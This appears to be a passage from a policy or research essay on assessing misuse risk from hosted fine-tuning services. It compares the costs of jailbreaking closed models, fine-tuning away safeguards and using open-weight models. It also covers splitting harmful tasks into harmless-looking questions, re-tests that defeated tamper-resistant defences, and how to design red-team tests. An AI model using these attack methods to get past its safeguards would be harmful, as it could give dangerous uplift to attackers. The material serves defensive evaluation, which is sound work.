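An attacker who can't fine-tune one model can look for another way to cause the same harm. Raising the cost of one route reduces the overall risk only if the others aren't already cheaper:

cost of the harm = min(hosted fine-tuning, jailbreaking a hosted model, modifying an open-weight model)

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing that attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, an attack that searched for a working prompt needed about 17 times as much as one that tried ready-made templates. The search needed 20 times as much computing on this model as on one with half a billion weights, while the templates needed less than three times as much. A developer who measured only the search, and not the attack that needs the least computing, would overestimate the protection.

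In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of jailbreaking closed models. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an expert. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of about $278 each. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

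An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. Their estimate assumes the attacker tries each candidate on a few requests before testing it fully, and it counts near-duplicates as one idea.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
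| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 entries mark cases where random search found no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if one exists among combinations like those tested, finding it would cost at least that much. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which may succeed where fixed ones fail.

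The other prices are also rough. They apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay $719 for chemistry on Grok 4.5, not $102. The automatic grader missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample, so some jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The models ranked in the same order whichever settings they used.

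At these prices, limits on fine-tuning matter more in biology than in chemistry. In chemistry, an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for about $100, or fine-tune away the safeguards of a much older model such as GPT-4.1 for about $50, so stricter limits on tuning GPT-4.1 would probably do little to reduce the overall risk. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so fine-tuning could be the cheapest way into a closed model.

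A developer whose model resists jailbreaks also risks more by offering fine-tuning. If a cheap tuning job could switch off refusals in a model like Claude Fable 5, it might bypass protection that took its developer more than a year of work. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to several layers of defence, which can include separate screens on requests and answers. A provider could keep those screens running on tuned models and pay testers to attack the combination. If the testers failed, the provider would have a reason to claim a discount even for safeguard removal.

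### Open-weight models and split tasks

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models and that the gap was narrowing. They also reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some methods meant to make open-weight models resist harmful changes. An attacker may therefore have to choose between limited training on a strong hosted model and unlimited training on a somewhat weaker open-weight one.

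Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, offer a way to measure what the stronger model adds. They define misuse uplift as:

uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the guarded strong model − share completed with a weak unguarded one

As open-weight models improve, the second share rises and the uplift shrinks, even if the hosted model hasn't changed.

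Brown and colleagues also studied an attack that needs neither fine-tuning nor a jailbreak, so limits on fine-tuning don't affect it. The attacker splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. On 50 hard biology questions, GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly, mostly because it refused, and 50.6% when the attacker split the questions up.

In the laboratory example, suppose an open-weight model needs $800,000 of training to reach the same threshold, another invented figure. If the developer offers open self-service, any attacker with $300,000 can succeed. If it offers only the vetted service, an attacker needs $800,000 and will use the open-weight model. The chain cap therefore stops attackers with between $300,000 and $800,000, but not the attacker with $1 million whom the assessor assumed. That range will narrow as open-weight models catch up.

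An easy alternative doesn't justify lowering the assumed budget for the developer's own model. The budget describes what an attacker could do with that model. The developer should compare that model with other routes in a separate step, when deciding how much a release would add to existing risk. The steps should be separate because the alternatives change. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so a developer who had justified weak limits by pointing to Grok 4.3 could no longer do so after Grok 4.5 was released.

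## Testing the assumed budget and revising it

An assumed budget is a prediction about how much an attacker can do to a model through the service. A developer can check it by paying people to attack the service, but only if the test could prove the prediction wrong. Testers with too little time or skill will fail however weak the limits are.

### Designing the test

The developer should first write down the claim in the same units as the budget. "Customers can't remove the safeguards" is too vague to test. A testable claim, with invented figures, would be that three skilled people with $50,000, 20 accounts and 90 days can't produce a model that answers most harmful requests.

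The testers should work as customers do, uploading data through the ordinary interface, paying the fees, waiting for the checks and losing accounts when the provider bans them. Staff who review flagged jobs shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers, because they might examine those accounts more closely than usual. A few other employees should know, so that they can stop the test in an emergency and delete the tuned models afterwards.

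An outside team with a bonus for bypassing the limits has more reason to persist than the employees who built them. It should start with all the published bypasses, since a real attacker can read them too. NIST also suggests waiving the terms of service for testers and making their task easier if they have fewer resources than the attacker.

For each attempt, the testers should record:

| Record | Use |
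|---|---|
| Dollars, including fees for failed jobs and the price of accounts | Gives the full cost of a success, not just the last training fee |
| Days elapsed and hours worked | Shows whether an attacker with less time would have given up |
| Jobs submitted and the stage at which each one failed | Identifies the limit that stopped each attempt |
| Accounts opened, banned and replaced | Shows whether bans slowed the team |
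| Method used | Prevents the assessor from counting near-identical attempts as separate ones |

A success rate alone doesn't show how much effort an attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies with a harmful request immediately with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have a 100% success rate after ten tries, although the second took ten times the effort. *Helpful to a Fault*, a 2026 paper on the misuse of AI agents, instead measures the time to the first success within a fixed budget. If testers spend $50,000 and 90 days without succeeding, the assessor should record the result as "more than $50,000 and 90 days", because they might have succeeded with another month.

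The team should also try its methods on an internal copy of the service with the limits switched off. If a method also fails on the copy, its failure on the real service is not evidence that the limits work. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for open-weight models, in which a defended and an undefended model are attacked in the same way.

Some of the testing needs no dangerous data. A cap on total training should work the same way whatever the customer teaches the model, so the team can test it with an obscure language. If the model keeps improving after a chain of fine-tuning jobs should have reached the cap, the provider is counting the training incorrectly.

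### Measuring ability as well as willingness

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises often stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what the same people could have done with ordinary tools such as a web search. A harmful answer can be wrong or useless, so the testers should score each successful model on how many harmful requests it answers and on how well it does the dangerous task, and compare both scores with those of the helpful-only model.

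In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs on a defended model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 during training, while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. In a run on another defended model, harmfulness rose only from 0.013 to 0.393, but general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537. An evaluator who measured only harmfulness would rank the first attack higher, even though it reduced the model's general ability.

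If testers tried only one attack method and it damaged the model, that result is not enough reason to assume attackers would have something weaker than the helpful-only model. Another method might remove the refusals and leave the model's ability intact.

### How small changes make a defence look stronger

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two defences that other researchers had reported as resistant to further training. RepNoise aims to remove the information a model uses to answer harmful questions. The version of TAR they tested was meant to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons. Tamirisa et al., in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had claimed that attackers couldn't remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of training steps.

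Qi and Wei's team tested TAR on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The defended model scored about 25%, the same as guessing among the four possible answers to each question. In the original tests, two of three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. The team repeated each attack five times using the original code, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the model without the defence.

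Other small changes also altered the results:

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds for RepNoise, whose original test kept the training examples in a fixed order | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended model |
| A widely used training program in place of the original researchers' own | Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently |
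| Slightly different training settings | An attack on TAR that sometimes failed became reliable |
| A chat format for the same questions, with answers read from the full text | An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any further training |

A later version of TAR fixed the problem with the question format, but it became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

These experiments used open-weight models, and Qi and colleagues say only that the lessons may carry over to closed ones. Some probably do. An attacker can run the same job several times on a hosted service, so testers should too, and question formats matter equally on both kinds of model. But the provider chooses the training program on a hosted service, so an attacker can't swap it for a better one.

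Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. Tamirisa et al. tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported the average, but 20 of the 28 were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used the technique that most clearly defeated the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average of 27.5% makes the defence look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked. An assessor should ask for the result of the most successful attack.

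Qi and colleagues also found that training on unrelated data restored much of what the two defences had supposedly removed. This affects which budget applies, because if a skill that seems absent is only suppressed, an attacker may be able to recover it for about the price of removing safeguards. Before deciding that a skill is absent, a developer should therefore train its helpful-only model briefly on related harmless material and test it again.

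Later work has found similar weaknesses. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' designers had reported almost no successful attacks. Zloczower and colleagues cite older advice to double the length of an attack and check that its success rate doesn't rise. On a hosted service, the testers could double their number of fine-tuning jobs, and a first success would show that they had stopped too early.

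A claim about fine-tuning limits should state the testers' skills, money, accounts and time, and name the model they attacked. Security ratings for safes are already this specific. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 20 failures in a row is:

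(1 − *p*)²⁰

The probability of no successes in 20 attempts falls to 5% when the success rate per attempt, *p*, is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 14%. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same thing happens with any number of attempts. If the attacker tries as often as the testers did, the result can't rule out a 95% chance of success. The testers need to make many more attempts than the attacker they want to rule out:

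| Failed attempts by testers | Highest success rate per attempt at 95% confidence | Highest chance that an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10% |

A large developer could afford 600 attempts, which cost $30,000 in training fees at $50 a job. But an attacker who spends $1 million at $150 per attempt gets more than 6,600 tries, so even 600 failures are very weak evidence that this attacker would fail. For safeguard removal, a discount based on failed attempts is realistic only for attackers with modest resources.

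The calculation also assumes independent attempts. Twenty small variations on one idea provide little more evidence than one attempt, and one failed attempt is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. The figures depend on the testers' skill, so a better attacker may do better. Paying several teams that can't see each other's work is likely to be more informative than paying one team to submit hundreds of similar jobs.

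A single success doesn't establish a precise cost either. If a team first succeeds on its tenth attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.25% to 34%, so the average attacker might need anywhere from about 3 to 400 attempts. The assessor should use the cheapest success in the budget and treat any estimate of the average as provisional until several teams have produced one.

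### What the written assessment should state

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to see from the record why the assumed budget is lower than the starting budget and when that reason expires. The table shows a record, with invented details, for the vetted service in the earlier example, where the cap on a chain of jobs reduced the assumed compute from $1 million to $100,000.

| Entry | Example |
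|---|---|
| Model, service and training methods | One named model, supervised fine-tuning only, one cloud platform |
| Starting budget | $1 million of compute, 12 months, 20 accounts, specialist biology data |
| Safeguard removal | No discount; the evaluators used a helpful-only model |
| Limit credited for capability addition | $100,000 cap over the whole chain of jobs |
| Evidence | Testers tried to exceed the cap with harmless data from five accounts and failed; three teams each needed about $300,000 of training to reach the danger threshold |
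| Who verified it | An outside firm with access to the job records |
| Limits not credited | Data screening, finished-model check and bans |
| Assumed budget | $100,000 of compute; all other components unchanged |
| When it lapses | Six months after the test, or earlier if the model, training methods, cap or access changes |

The verifier shouldn't be the team that runs the limit. Listing the limits that earned no credit also matters, because it keeps a later assessor from counting the data screen as an extra safeguard without new evidence.

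When an entry lapses, the assumed budget should return to its starting value until someone repeats the test. In this example, the attacker would again be assumed to have $1 million and could reach the threshold, so the developer would have to retest in time or suspend fine-tuning. If the old figure stayed in force until someone objected, nobody would have much reason to repeat an expensive test.

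### Events that call for revision

A lapse date covers gradual change, but some events should reopen the assessment immediately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the release of a fine-tuning API among the changes that matter for testing, along with outside discoveries of new ways around safeguards.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A stronger model becomes tunable | The helpful-only test, and how much training reaches the danger threshold |
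| The provider offers a new training method | Whether each limit covers it, and how the provider counts its compute |
| A threshold changes | The detection and false-positive rates, or the total that a cap allows |
| More customers get access | The accounts and skills to assume, and whether vetting still works at the new volume |
| An outside researcher reports a bypass | Every discount that relies on the bypassed limit |

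Threshold changes are the easiest to miss. The customer in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* noticed a change only because a job that had previously passed began to fail. The reply didn't explain the cause but advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

That customer complained because the check had apparently become stricter. If a check becomes looser, neither honest customers nor attackers have a reason to complain, so an assessor can't rely on user reports to discover the change. The provider could submit the same set of harmless and malicious reference jobs every week and alert the assessor if any result changes. The provider should use the malicious jobs only internally and delete the resulting models.

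Access can also widen while the technical limits stay the same. If a provider moves a model from invitation only to general availability, it may keep the same data screen and training cap, but the assessment can no longer rely on evidence from vetting. When access narrows, as in OpenAI's wind-down, the developer can take its time revising the assumption about newcomers' accounts, because a delay only leaves the assessment too cautious.

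After a credible report of a bypass, the developer should stop assuming that the limit reduces an attacker's budget, even before investigating. It can then try to reproduce the bypass, repair the limit and repeat the original test, adding variations on the reported method. It should also search past fine-tuning jobs for the same method, since whoever reported it may not have been the first to find it.

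### Common mistakes and how they show

A reviewer can spot many errors in the written assessment without repeating any experiments.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating a cap on one job as a cap on the attacker | No figure for several jobs in sequence or for extra accounts |
| Assuming the limits hold from the start | A small starting budget and no recorded discount |
| Multiplying detection rates | A very low combined figure without a test of all the limits together |
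| Using evidence from another model or method | The model, method or date in the evidence doesn't match the service under review |
| Measuring only refusals | A compliance rate but no capability score |
| Leaving out the comparison without limits | Failed attacks on the real service, with no sign that the methods work anywhere |
| Averaging over attacks | One overall result instead of a result for each method |
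| Stopping when the result looks good | The test ended before the planned date or before the team had spent its money |

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to lower the assumed budget whatever the tests find, even after several independent teams have failed to get past a well-defined limit. Keeping the budget high is reasonable if the developer fears a group with far more resources than the testers, but the assessment should name that group and explain why it would try to get past the limit instead of modifying an open-weight model.
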